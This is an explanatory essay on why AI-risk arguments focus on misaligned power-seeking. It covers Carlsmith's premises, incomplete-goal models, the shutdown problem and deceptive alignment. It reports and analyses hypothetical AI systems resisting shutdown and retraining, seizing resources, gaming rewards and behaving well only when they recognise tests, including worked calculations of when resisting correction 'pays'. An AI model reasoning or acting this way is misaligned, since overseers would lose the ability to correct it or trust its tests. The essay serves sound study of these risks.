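# Why arguments about AI risk single out power-seeking among misaligned behaviors

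## What is the claim that power-seeking is the dangerous kind of misalignment?

An AI system can depart from its designers' intentions in many ways, such as misreading an instruction, flattering its users, cheating on a test or pursuing a badly chosen target. Researchers who worry about existential risk from AI (the risk of human extinction or some equally lasting ruin) are usually concerned with a narrower problem, an AI system that works to gain or keep power its designers never meant it to have. They call this misaligned power-seeking, and the best-known arguments for existential risk from AI depend on it.

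In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021) explains the focus on power-seeking with an imaginary AI system that runs an electrical grid. Its designers want it to send electricity to two towns, A and B, but a flaw in its objectives makes it supply only town A during certain storms. People in town B may suffer badly without power. Still, the failure doesn't threaten humanity's future, and it would end once someone noticed, took the grid off automatic control and repaired the system.

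The case changes if the system keeps its flawed goal but adds two behaviors that Carlsmith names as missing from the original. It hacks into more computing resources to better calculate how to get electricity to town A, and it resists when people try to take the grid out of its control. The goal is no worse than before, but the harm can now reach people with no connection to the grid, starting with the owners of those computers. The obvious repair also may not work, because an engineer who wants to restore power to town B must first overcome the system's resistance.

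Carlsmith defines misaligned behavior as unintended behavior that comes from problems with an AI system's objectives, rather than from a lack of skill. If a system built to make money on the stock market loses money because it was wrong about which way a share price would go, its behavior is unintended but not misaligned, because it was pursuing the right objective. He compares an employee who gives a bad presentation with one who steals from the company. Carlsmith admits that he has no rigorous way to separate these two kinds of failure, and he doubts that the distinction is always deep. A blackout in town B could come from a flawed goal or from a poor model of the weather, and the two might look the same from outside. Carlsmith stipulates that the objectives are at fault in his example.

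Power, in the same usage, is whatever helps a wide variety of agents pursue a wide variety of goals: money, computing resources, access, influence. Delegated power is power that people deliberately give an AI system, such as control of the grid. Acquired power, such as the hacked computers, is power the system gains without its designers intending it. Direct harm, such as the blackout, is damage a system does by pursuing a faulty goal with the power it already has. Misaligned power-seeking is an AI system's active effort to gain or keep power in ways its designers did not intend, because of problems with its objectives. A trading system that earns its owner a fortune is not an example, because its designers intended that gain.

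The hacked computers also show why a system would seek power. The grid system's final goal, which it pursues for its own sake, is to supply town A. Getting computers is an instrumental goal, which it pursues only because computers help it supply town A. Carlsmith leaves aside AI systems that might come to value power for its own sake. The argument also doesn't require AI systems to want things in any deep psychological sense. *Loss of control*, a guide from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, makes this point with a self-driving car. Saying that the car has the goal of reaching its destination is useful because it helps people predict what the car will do. By the same standard, the grid system has a goal if it behaves as though it represents an outcome, plans for it and adapts when something gets in the way.

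### The six premises

Most software could not act on the fact that power is useful, so Carlsmith restricts his argument to APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems. Such a system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring real power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering or persuasion. It uses a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. That model represents the effects of gaining or losing power well enough that the system could predict the results of having more computing power about as well as a person could. AlphaGo, the program that beat top human players at the board game Go, makes plans but models only the Go board, so it lacks strategic awareness.

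In 2021, Carlsmith thought that AI systems at the time lacked this kind of planning, strategic awareness, or both. By February 2025, in the essay *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?*, Carlsmith thought that existing AI agents already met many of the conditions in a closely related set.

The 2021 argument has six premises, all about the period up to 2070:

1. It becomes possible and financially feasible to build APS systems.
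2. People have strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways, on any input they would meet in use, than to build ones that would do so but still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some deployed APS systems do seek power in unintended and high-impact ways, because of problems with their objectives, and together cause something like a trillion dollars of damage or more.
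5. Some of this power-seeking grows, in total, until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity.
6. This disempowerment is an existential catastrophe.

Disempowerment here means a lasting loss of nearly everyone's ability to shape their own future. An existential catastrophe is the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, by extinction or otherwise. Carlsmith treats these as separate premises because someone could accept that people lose power but deny that this would destroy humanity's long-term potential. He is concerned with disempowerment that AI systems impose on people who have lost control of them, and he does not assume that humans should always keep power.

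The fourth premise concerns only power-seeking. Suppose the original grid system, with no hacking and no resistance, ran the grid of half a continent and its flaw caused two trillion dollars of damage in one winter. That would be a disaster caused by misalignment, but it would not make the fourth premise true. The fifth premise has the same restriction, because it requires "this power-seeking" to grow.

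Carlsmith's full wording of the third premise also mentions power-seeking, but his abstract states that premise in terms of aligned and misaligned systems generally. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) also uses the broader wording, and labels the third premise "Alignment Difficulty" and the fourth "Power-Seeking". On that wording, the fourth premise alone must establish that systems with bad objectives would seek power because of them. Thorstad, a philosopher, calls Carlsmith's argument a leading formulation but denies that its defenders have shown that AI systems would seek power to a catastrophic degree.

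Each premise assumes that the earlier ones hold, so multiplying their probabilities gives the overall probability. Carlsmith put about 65% on the first premise and about 5% on all six together, which implies roughly 8% for the remaining five if APS systems become feasible. In May 2022 he added a note that his overall estimate had risen above 10%. These estimates reflect when he made them. He called the 5% figure "highly-unstable" when he gave it, and the report's example of a language model was GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020.

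### Why power-seeking in particular

Carlsmith gives his reason for the choice in a short passage near the start of the report. It relies on correction, which means people noticing that an AI system misbehaves and stopping, retraining or containing it. In steps, the reasoning goes like this:

1. An AI system that does not seek to gain or keep power may cause a lot of harm, but the power it already has limits that harm.
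2. Such a system will not fight to keep its power when people try to stop it.
3. People should therefore notice the failure, contain it and correct it before it reaches an existential scale.
4. A system that does seek power can add to the power it started with, and it works against the people who try to stop it.
5. So, among the unintended things AI systems might do, power-seeking is the most salient route to existential catastrophe.

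Some of this is true by definition, since a system that fought to keep its power would be power-seeking. The limit on harm is a matter of degree, though. Carlsmith writes only that existing power limits the harm "more easily", and a system to which people have delegated a great deal could do great damage before anyone stepped in. The conclusion about correction also depends on people noticing the problem and being able and willing to act. Carlsmith does not claim to prove that they would, only that without power-seeking it is "much harder to see why" they would fail.

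Carlsmith's main comparison is with a nuclear accident, where contamination is hard to clean up and contain but is not trying to spread. He concedes in a footnote that pathogens and computer viruses come closer, because they are optimized to copy themselves, but says they still lack the relevant kind of agency and intelligence. In *Video and Transcript of Presentation on Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI*, from a March 2022 talk to a Harvard student group, he paired the nuclear accident with a plane crash, after which the plane "sits there having crashed". He said an AI system that actively worked against the cleanup would be a kind of problem "we have basically never faced".

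Three reasons support the focus on power-seeking:

- **Resistance to correction.** People who shut a system down or retrain it take power away from it, so a system that seeks power has grounds to hide from them, mislead them or block them.
- **Self-reinforcement.** Power can help a system gain more power, as in a scenario from 80,000 Hours where copies of an AI system earn money, do research and use computing resources more efficiently to expand their own numbers.
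- **Usefulness for many goals.** Power helps with almost any final goal, so one can expect many different faulty goals to lead to power-seeking without knowing which of them a system has.

The last of these reasons rests on what philosophers call instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals tend to share some instrumental goals, such as survival and acquiring resources. Carlsmith takes his list of such goals from Nick Bostrom, who followed Steve Omohundro. Usefulness for many goals makes power-seeking more likely, while resistance and self-reinforcement would make it worse if it happened. The argument needs both parts, because a terrible failure that almost no faulty goal produces would not deserve to be singled out, nor would a common one that people could easily undo.

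### How much the claim covers

"Most salient" is a modest phrase, and Carlsmith says his argument is "not the only version" of the worry about AI. The comparison covers only unintended AI behavior, so it leaves out people who deliberately use AI to do harm. It also doesn't imply that every case of power-seeking is dangerous. Carlsmith borrows Ben Garfinkel's example of a robot police officer that pins down the wrong person but otherwise still obeys human instructions. This is misaligned power-seeking of a sort, but it gives no reason to worry about humanity's future. The argument doesn't require a sudden leap in AI abilities or a single system that comes to dominate the world, and its fifth premise allows for many failures adding up.

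Some researchers think other risks matter about as much as power-seeking. One is reckless agents, which pursue an assigned task without regard for the damage they do or the limits on them. Another is people gradually handing control to AI systems that don't seek it. This view is consistent with most of what Carlsmith wrote, but these researchers disagree with him about which risk is most salient.

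Carlsmith has kept his focus on power-seeking. In *Video and transcript of talk on giving AIs safe motivations* (2025), he told an audience at the University of Texas at Austin that he would discuss the version of the alignment problem "that I think is highest stakes", in which AI agents could disempower humanity and might be motivated to do it. He said that AI could create other problems too, and that he was talking about something recognizably like a violent coup, not gradual disempowerment.

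Carlsmith has changed his account of why an AI system would try to seek power. In the February 2025 essay, he wrote that he had left instrumental convergence "too amorphous" in earlier work. He now argues that whether a system tries depends not only on having some incentive to seek power, but also on how likely the attempt is to succeed, what the system would have to do along the way, and how good it considers its best alternative. For example, being able to use extra money is not enough to make an employee hack the payroll. Carlsmith has since joined the AI company Anthropic, though he said in *Video and transcript of talk on human-like-ness in AI safety* (2025) that he was speaking only for himself.

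### Who holds the view today

80,000 Hours ranks loss of control among the world's most pressing problems, and its reasoning follows Carlsmith's closely. Fenwick and Qureshi (2025) wrote the original version of its guide, *Risks From power-seeking AI Systems*, whose title shows the emphasis on power-seeking more plainly than the current one. The guide argues that AI systems with long-term goals may seek power because power serves those goals, and may resist attempts to reprogram them. It acknowledges that in May 2026 the nonprofit evaluator METR wrote that no major AI company had reported clear evidence of AI systems trying to undermine human control or seek "long-term power". 80,000 Hours replies that such evidence might not appear at this stage and might be harder to detect later. The reply is fair, but it means that this part of the case rests more on argument than on observation.

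Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about advanced AI, make a much stronger claim in *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast et al., 2025). They write that if anyone builds superintelligent AI with anything like current methods, the expected outcome is human extinction. Their summary goes straight from the premise that such systems would very likely pursue the wrong goals to the conclusion that building them would be lethally dangerous, whereas Carlsmith puts several uncertain steps between the two.

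In his Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, Paul Christiano warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (Field, *'Sock puppets'*, 2026). Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, the technique of training AI models on people's ratings of their answers. Part of the worry is that training rewards AI systems for high scores rather than teaching them to help people, and that they are learning to game the scoring.

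In a passage quoted in *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), Christiano described a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursue goals and "call the shots", and a person who wanted to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die. Even if they did not, he said, a takeover would be "sort of the end of human sovereignty and self-determination". He put the chance of a takeover within three years at "something like a coin flip" if AI development continues as fast as possible.

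A few days later, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Paul Christiano put the risk of an AI takeover over the next year closer to 10% than to 1% (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and on its safety committee (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*), but he stressed that he was speaking as a private citizen.

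Christiano's "takeover" is close to the disempowerment in Carlsmith's fifth premise. Carlsmith's updated estimate in 2022 was more than 10% over nearly five decades, while Christiano gives about the same figure for a single year. Both estimates are personal judgments.

In a lecture that Gibbs (2026) covered in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, Christiano also explained why such systems would be hard to stop. He said an AI system working against a company or a government could recruit human allies and play people with conflicting goals against each other. If a government then took dramatic steps to shut the AI down, an ordinary person might not be able to tell whether the trouble came from the AI, from the government abusing it, or from the companies that built it.

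## How much harm can a faulty goal do without any search for power?

Carlsmith's grid system does direct harm when it cuts off town B, because it causes the damage with control that its designers gave it. Smaller failures of this kind are easy to find. Carlsmith describes an AI system whose trainers wanted it to complete a boat race and rewarded it for hitting green blocks along the way. It learned to drive in circles, hitting the same blocks over and over, which required control of nothing except the boat.

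The harm begins when designers choose a goal that usually goes along with what they want but leaves part of it out, as the reward for hitting blocks left out finishing the race. The system then searches for the behavior that scores best on that goal, and it gives up the omitted part wherever that raises its score. A system that searches only a little may never find such behavior, because hitting blocks and making progress normally go together. Carlsmith notes that this connection is more likely to break as the system optimizes more powerfully.

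In *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), the computer scientist Stuart Russell considers a system that optimizes a function of several variables when its objective depends on only some of them. He writes that it "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, the outcome may be very bad. AI Impacts, a research group that collects arguments about AI risk, reproduces this passage next to Russell's claim that any sufficiently capable system will prefer to keep existing and to acquire resources. The two claims are independent, since a system can push a variable to an extreme without acquiring anything.

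Russell wrote that extremes "often" result, and critics have asked how often. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, accepts his claim for systems that push some variable to unusual levels, but doubts it for systems whose variables only need to reach plausible values. *AGI is likely to be cautious* argues that extremes are likely only if the system knows its environment perfectly, which no real system does. I think this second objection is weaker than it looks, because uncertainty gives a system reason to be careful with whatever might affect its score, but no reason to protect something it knows has no effect.

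A system pushes an omitted variable to an extreme when the variable uses resources that the system could put toward its goal. Reducing the variable frees those resources, so the system keeps gaining until there are none left to take. A variable that doesn't compete with the goal for resources may stay where it was.

### The cancer example

Russell's best-known illustration, which Thorstad quotes, is from the 2019 book *Human Compatible*. People ask a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible. Within hours it reads the biomedical literature and comes up with millions of untested compounds. Within weeks it gives every living person several kinds of tumor, because that is the fastest way to run the trials. The goal includes finding a cure quickly but not protecting the health of the people in the trials.

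Thorstad objects that this could happen only if designers gave a system its goals in a very primitive form. He asked GPT-4o, which he calls far from the best model, to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only goal was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It listed sensible strategies. When he asked whether it would infect everyone with tumors, it answered no and gave moral reasons.

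Nick Bostrom had already answered a version of this objection in *Is the Default Outcome Doom?*, a chapter of his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He argues that a superintelligent system may well understand what its programmers meant, but if its final goal is something else, it will use that understanding only to further the goal. GPT-4o's answer is decent evidence that a typed instruction doesn't become a language model's whole goal. It is weaker evidence about what a model would do as an agent with real power to act, and it doesn't rule out gaps in the objectives that training instills.

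The example has another problem as an illustration of direct harm. Nobody would give a research system the means to cause tumors in every living person. A system confined to one laboratory could do something terrible to its volunteers, but it could not directly harm anyone else without first gaining access to them. The faulty goal explains why the system would run such trials, but the scale of the disaster depends on power that the system would have had to acquire.

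### A model with a fixed budget

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out when an incomplete goal does more harm than good. Their model has a human, who stands for any designer, and a robot, which stands for any AI system. It makes these assumptions:

- The state of the world is a list of L attributes. The human values all of them, and more of any attribute is always better.
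- A physical limit forces trade-offs, because more of any attribute uses up some of what is available.
- Each attribute has a floor below which it cannot fall.
- The robot's goal depends on only J of the attributes, where J is smaller than L, and its score rises with each of those.
- The robot changes the world gradually, always within the physical limit, until its score is as high as it can go or grows without bound.

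Their first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute omitted from the robot's goal ends up at its minimum. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly, use what this frees to raise an attribute in its goal, and get a higher score, so the world would not yet have settled.

Suppose a system divides a budget of 100 units among four attributes, and the value to people is the sum of the square roots of the four amounts. Each additional unit of an attribute then adds less value than the one before. The best division is 25 units each, which gives 5 + 5 + 5 + 5 = 20. If the system's goal includes only two of the attributes, it puts 50 units into each of those, and the value is √50 + √50, or about 14.1. People lose 5.9, a little under a third of what they could have had.

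The path to that result also matters. Suppose the two attributes in the goal start out scarce, with 16 units each, while the other two start with 34 each.

| Units in each included attribute | Units in each omitted attribute | System's score | Value to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 34 | 8.0 | 19.7 |
| 25 | 25 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| 36 | 14 | 12.0 | 19.5 |
| 45 | 5 | 13.4 | 17.9 |
| 49 | 1 | 14.0 | 16.0 |
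| 50 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the system makes people better off. The value to them then falls slowly, and it drops fastest at the very end, when the system destroys the last of the omitted attributes to raise its score only slightly. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found a similar rise and fall in their own example, a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but its goal includes only the first two.

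In the budget example the loss can't exceed 20, because no attribute can fall below zero. The second theorem covers worse cases. For any level of value, however low, the robot's pursuit of its goal will eventually bring the world down to that level or below if an omitted attribute has a low enough floor. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this guarantee holds exactly when, for every level of value, the set of feasible states at least that good is compact. Here that roughly means that changing the world too far in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or below that level. Some kinds of diminishing returns are enough to meet this condition.

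Suppose the floor for the two omitted attributes is −50, as if the system could run up debts in them, and each unit below zero reduces the value to people by one. The system drives both down to −50, which frees another 100 units, and puts 100 units into each attribute in its goal. The value to people is 10 + 10 − 50 − 50 = −80. Lowering the floor further would make the result worse, without limit.

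In a sense, the theorem proves that an incomplete goal can do unlimited direct harm, but it assumes a system with complete control. The robot in the model can move every attribute that people value to any level that physics allows, and in the basic version nobody can interrupt it, so it has no need to seek power. It doesn't follow that a system in charge of one factory could do unlimited harm.

### When the system can enlarge its budget

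Now suppose the 100 units belong to one town, and three neighboring towns have 100 units each. The neighbors divide theirs evenly, so each of those towns gets a value of 20. The system's faulty goal still lowers its own town's value by 5.9, and the neighbors lose nothing.

If the system takes the neighbors' 300 units, it has 400 to spend. It puts 200 into each of its two attributes and scores about 28.3, twice as much as before. The neighbors' value falls from 60 to 0, and the total across the four towns falls from 74.1 to 28.3. The system's town is better off than it would have been with a perfect goal and only its original 100 units.

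In this example the system's score is the square root of twice its budget, so each extra unit adds less than the one before but always adds something. When the system has 10,000 units, taking one more raises its score by only about 0.007 and lowers the previous owners' by about 0.2 on average. A system whose goal gives no weight to those owners would still take the unit, unless doing so would hinder its goal or risk hindering it.

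Fixing the original flaw wouldn't help the neighbors. A system whose goal included all four of its own town's attributes would score 20 with its own budget and 40 with everyone's. It would still gain by taking the neighbors' budgets, because its goal leaves the neighbors out.

While a system with a faulty goal uses only what people gave it, the harm it can do has a limit, which depends on how much they gave it and how far it can deplete or degrade things. Once it can acquire more power, that limit rises with everything it takes.

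### When people die as a side effect

Some of the best-known scenarios seem to blur this distinction because the AI system destroys people without aiming to. In one, which Bostrom calls infrastructure profusion, an agent turns large parts of the reachable universe into infrastructure for some goal and ruins humanity's future as a side effect. In his example, an AI system with the goal of evaluating the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, converts the Solar System, including the bodies of the people who wanted the answer, into computing hardware. The harm comes from building the hardware, not from the answer, which Bostrom points out is harmless.

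Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI make a similar argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, on the book's website, they write that the most likely result of rushing to build smarter-than-human AI is that the AI consumes the Earth for resources and wipes out humanity in the process. Soares told the podcast Clearer Thinking that "we tend to die as a side effect" if AI systems don't care about people and use the world's resources for their own ends.

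An AI system takes resources as a means to its goal, but whether the taking itself seriously harms people depends on what it takes. If it takes over idle computers, the owners suffer a theft, and any serious harm comes from what the system does with the computers. If it takes the farmland that feeds a country, people starve whatever the system builds there. So in the scenarios that Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Soares describe, taking resources is both the means and the harm. Calling the deaths a "side effect" means that the system has no hostile motive, but they still aren't direct harm in the sense used here.

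Most cases can be sorted by asking whether the harm would still happen if the system had only the power people delegated to it. Town B would still lose its electricity. But a system that worked on the Riemann hypothesis with only the computers it was assigned would hurt nobody. Infrastructure profusion therefore counts as harm through acquired power, which supports the focus on power-seeking.

The test is unclear when people delegate power in open-ended terms. For example, a purchasing system told to buy whatever a factory needs might legally buy up the world's supply of a metal that hospitals also need. Its owners allowed it to acquire things, but surely not on that scale. Carlsmith's definition depends on what the designers intended, which he admits is vague. He counts power-seeking as unintended even when designers think it likely and deploy the system anyway, but says this choice isn't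 particularly principled.

Bostrom argues that giving the system a modest goal doesn't easily avoid the problem. A system told to make at least a million paperclips can never be completely certain that it has succeeded, so it has a reason to make more. If it is told to make exactly a million, it can recount and reinspect them, and build more computers to check for mistakes. Each precaution slightly raises the probability of success, and the goal includes no penalty for taking it.

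The argument depends on that last condition. Bostrom exempts systems whose goals penalize plans with very wide effects, and *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group guide to his chapter, adds that short time horizons and goals that take few resources to fulfil should make large investments in infrastructure less worthwhile. The argument also depends on whether the system could get the resources. Bostrom's scenarios assume that it has a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that nobody is strong enough to stop it. A Lawfare review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book lists three questions that the book leaves open, including whether misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity.

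### What keeps direct harm limited

Bostrom writes that when a weak system malfunctions, "the fallout is limited". But he names two ways for a misbehaving system to cause an existential catastrophe: it may be strong enough to gain a decisive advantage, or it may already have one. In the second case, it doesn't need to seek power. To use another of his examples, a system that already controlled everything and had the goal of making people smile could harm them directly by paralyzing their faces into permanent smiles. How much direct harm a faulty goal can do therefore depends on how much control people delegate to the system.

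The harm depends on how many copies of a system are in use, as well as on the power of each one. Suppose a thousand towns each use their own system, and each system fails on one day in a hundred. If the failures are independent, about ten towns have a failure on a typical day, and the other 990 can help them. If the systems are all copies with the same flaw, and the same conditions trigger it everywhere, all thousand fail together on one day in a hundred, and no town can help the others. The average number of failures is the same in both cases.

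People also have to notice the damage, and they may not. Designers often leave something out of a goal because it is hard to measure, which also makes its decline hard to detect. In the content recommendation example, revenue is easy to measure and community well-being is extremely hard to measure. Training can make damage even harder to notice. Carlsmith mentions a system trained on human feedback to grasp an object, which moved its hand so that it only looked to people as though it was grasping it.

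The amount of harm also depends on whether people can undo it. In the budget example, they can stop the system at 50, 50, 0 and 0, move the units back and return to a value of 20. If the omitted attributes stand for a species or human lives, people can't reverse the losses. Stopping the system then only prevents further losses, and the steepest losses can come late, as the table shows.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyze two remedies. The first is to make the robot leave every attribute omitted from its goal unchanged. Any gain in its score then benefits people, but the two researchers concede that it is hard to keep a system from affecting a large and unknown set of things. The second is to have a human look at the world at fixed intervals and either change the goal, leave it alone or switch the robot off.

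Correction doesn't help if the robot might destroy a great deal of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain. The safest policy then is to switch it off immediately and get nothing from it. So Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that the robot wastes nothing and that the human gives it a goal made up of the attributes that currently matter most at the margin. Near the starting point, any rise in the robot's score then makes people better off. The human can repeat the process with a new goal each time, much as people in the budget example could stop the system at 25 units each, before the decline begins.

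For this to work, the robot must change the world slowly enough for the human to react. It must also not hinder the human's ability to change its goal, and a robot that sought to keep its power would have a reason to hinder it.

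## Why does it matter that a power-seeking system resists correction?

A system that resists correction can learn from each attempt to stop it and respond to the next one. A method's past success is therefore weaker evidence that it will work again than it would be after a nuclear accident, which Carlsmith uses as a comparison. Contamination doesn't adapt to cleanup, so a method that works in January still works in December, and a crew that removes a fifth of the remaining contamination each month has about 7% of it left after a year.

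Engineers have little practice with systems that resist correction. Carlsmith thinks computer security may be the closest discipline, because it plans for opponents who choose their own strategies. Planes and rockets are never "trying to appear safer than they are", and engineers made them safer by learning from many crashes and explosions that each did limited harm. He compares misaligned power-seeking to the escape of an engineered virus, which leaves much less room to learn from mistakes.

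### When resistance pays

Almost any goal gives a system a reason to resist correction, because the system can't pursue the goal once people have switched it off. The philosopher Elliott Thornley quotes Stuart Russell's version of this point in *The shutdown problem* (2024): "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". A robot with the goal of fetching coffee has this reason even if it doesn't fear death.

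Retraining threatens a goal in the same way. If engineers retrain the grid system to supply both towns, it will run as well as before but will no longer put town A first in a storm, which is a loss by the standard of its present goal. Much of the research deals with shutdown because it is the simplest case of correction. *Human Control* (2023) suggests that solving shutdown is probably key to handling corrections in general, since a system that has shut down is unlikely to resist further correction.

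Suppose the expected value, measured by the grid system's goal, is 100 units if the system keeps running. It is 10 if the system accepts shutdown, because its replacement will still supply town A in good weather. Resisting lowers the value by 5 units whether or not it works, and it works with probability q. If it fails, the system is shut down and the value is 10 minus the 5 lost by resisting.

- Accepting shutdown is worth 10.
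- Resisting is worth 100q + 10(1 − q) − 5, which equals 5 + 90q.

Resisting is the better choice for the system when 5 + 90q is more than 10, where q is the chance that resistance succeeds. This is true whenever q is above about 5.6% (5/90). Even an attempt with a 10% chance of success is worth making, because its expected value is 14, compared with 10 for not resisting.

Thornley proves a more general result about an agent that can try to stop people from pressing a shutdown button, try to get them to press it, or leave the button alone. Under six conditions, the agent will reliably try to keep the button from being pressed if it prefers what happens when the button stays unpressed, and will try to get it pressed if it has the opposite preference. The conditions include that the agent thinks at least one step ahead and doesn't care about interfering with the button as such.

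An agent that didn't care when it shut down would escape this result, but such an agent is hard to make useful. Thornley imagines an agent that discovers facts. It could have a short life or a long one and discover 0 to 5 facts in either, which gives 36 ways to pair a short life with a long one. To be useful, it should prefer more facts to fewer when the length of life is the same. If its preferences are consistent and it can rank any two options, counting ties, it can be indifferent in at most 6 of those pairs. In the other 30 or more, it prefers one life to the other, so it may have a reason to interfere with the shutdown button.

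### What would remove the incentive

The 5.6% threshold depends on the numbers in the example. Some changes raise it, and others make resistance pointless:

| Change to the example | Resisting pays when q exceeds |
|---|---|
| No change | 5.6% |
| The task is nearly done, so running on is worth only 12 | never |
| A failed attempt costs another 90 units | 53% |
| The system dislikes resisting as much as losing 100 units | never |
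| It has the same dislike, but running on is worth 1,000 | 11% |

A system whose goal ends with its task has less reason to resist correction, because it soon has little left to gain. Carlsmith thinks short-term goals might help for a similar reason, but he expects people to want AI systems that run companies and manage long experiments. Thornley finds a mathematical version of this tension, in which more patient agents are more useful but will also give up more to avoid shutdown. For example, an agent patient enough to prefer 101 facts at the next step to 50 facts now would also give up 50 facts now to prevent a shutdown that would keep it from getting the 101.

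Some goals only appear to have an end point. Bostrom's paperclip maker, for example, can always do more to make sure that it has succeeded. Goldstein and Robinson call this "entrenchment" in *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024).

People usually rely on penalties for failed resistance when dealing with each other. Carlsmith gives the example of Bob, a contractor who wants money for himself. His employer pays him for his work, keeps him away from the company's bank account, and relies on the law to make theft not worth the risk. But if Bob became much better at avoiding detection, the same penalty would deter him less. In the table's third case, a system with a 95% chance of success would still resist, because it would be unlikely to face the penalty.

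A preference against resisting has an advantage over a penalty, because it counts against the attempt even when the attempt would succeed. But Thornley worries that developers couldn't be confident they had trained it in properly. The preference might be too weak, so that an unusually large opportunity outweighed it, as in the last row. Or it might be too narrow, because the system might learn to avoid only the kinds of interference that developers had thought to train against. Thornley claims only that nobody understands these systems well enough to know that the training had worked, not that it would fail.

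### Does a shutdown request change the calculation?

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that arguments of this kind leave out how a request to stop can change what a system prefers. His dog would rather eat something it has found on a walk, but drops it when he asks. An AI system might likewise prefer to keep running until someone asks it to stop, and then prefer to stop.

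An urgent request to stop is also evidence of danger, because the people making it may have noticed a disaster coming. Suppose the grid system counts such a disaster as a loss of 1,000 units. Even if resisting used no resources and was certain to succeed, the system would accept shutdown once it estimated the chance of disaster at more than about 8%. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) develops a related approach, in which the system's payoff is how well it satisfies human preferences and its uncertainty about those preferences helps keep it safe.

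This works only if the system's goal counts the disaster as a loss. Thorstad accepts that a system with little concern for people wouldn't respond to the request this way, but he thinks defenders of the argument need to show why developers would build one. There is a large gap between an AI system that doesn't always do what people want and one that would cause an existential catastrophe after an emphatic warning.

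The objection weakens the claim that almost any faulty goal leads to resistance, since a faulty goal can still include some concern for what people want. It doesn't apply to the grid system Carlsmith describes if that system's goal includes only town A's supply. So the strength of this reason for singling out power-seeking depends partly on how much concern for people remains in the faulty goals that training produces.

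### Why passing tests proves less

Developers usually look for problems by testing. Suppose a system has a passive fault, like a crack in a beam, and three independent checks each miss it 10% of the time. The chance that all three miss it is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. Three more such checks would reduce that to one in a million.

Now suppose a system would misbehave in real use, but recognizes all three checks as tests 90% of the time and behaves well whenever it does. It passes all three about 90% of the time. Adding three more checks that it recognizes just as easily makes almost no difference. The checks are no longer independent, because the system can pass all of them using the same ability to recognize tests.

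The difference is larger from the developers' point of view. Suppose one system in ten has the fault and sound systems always pass. After three passes, the chance that a system has the passive fault falls from 10% to about one in 9,000. If faulty systems recognize tests, the chance falls only to about 9%, so the developers have learned very little.

The 90% figure is only an assumption, and the example also needs the system to have a reason to pass. Carlsmith explains that a system with long-term goals could have one, because deployment gives it more influence to pursue those goals, while bad behavior in a test invites correction. It therefore has an incentive to be helpful during testing, and that helpfulness also persuades people to deploy it. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, call the result deceptive alignment, in which a system appears safe during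 development and becomes dangerous in use.

A system can't behave well only during tests if it can't tell them from real use, so developers can make tests more informative by making them more like real use. Carlsmith doubts that they can make the two identical, partly because the world changes after testing. Real use also gives a system real influence, and a sophisticated system might recognize that difference.

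Bostrom calls the most serious version of this problem the treacherous turn. A weak AI system cooperates, and cooperates better as it gets smarter. Once it is strong enough to succeed, it turns on people without warning and begins to remake the world to suit its own goals. People may have spent years seeing smarter systems behave better, and so wrongly expect the same of the next one.

The system can start resisting shutdown without any change in its goal. With the heavy penalty in the table, the grid system would accept shutdown if its chance of successful resistance was 20% or 50%, but it would resist at 60%. Until it resisted, an observer who saw only its behavior couldn't distinguish it from a system whose goal gave it no reason to resist. The penalty keeps people safe in the meantime, but it also prevents the failed attempts that would have revealed the problem.

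### Would early attempts give people warning?

To resist correction, a system normally needs the strategic awareness that Carlsmith's argument assumes and some means of preventing a shutdown. Thornley gives MuZero, Google DeepMind's game-playing system, as an example of a system with neither. It doesn't know that people could shut it down, and it couldn't stop them if it did. Bales and colleagues note that Eric Drexler, who studies alternatives to AI agents, thinks people can and should build advanced AI without goals of the relevant kind.

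Behavior that looks like deception can arise with much less understanding. Carlsmith describes an experiment in which the computer scientist Charles Ofria deleted simulated organisms if they replicated faster than their parents in a test environment. The population evolved to replicate slowly in the test environment and quickly elsewhere. No organism planned this, since the deletions favored those that behaved differently under test. Still, this evolved habit is far from a strategy for keeping control of a power grid.

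If the abilities needed to resist correction develop gradually, the first systems that try should be bad at it. Ben Garfinkel, whom Carlsmith quotes, has argued that with gradual progress people should notice a real problem well before it becomes catastrophic, and would then presumably not keep building systems that fail in the same way. Carlsmith calls these early failures warning shots. He agrees that they are likely if the problem is real and that they should worry people a great deal, but he doubts they would be enough.

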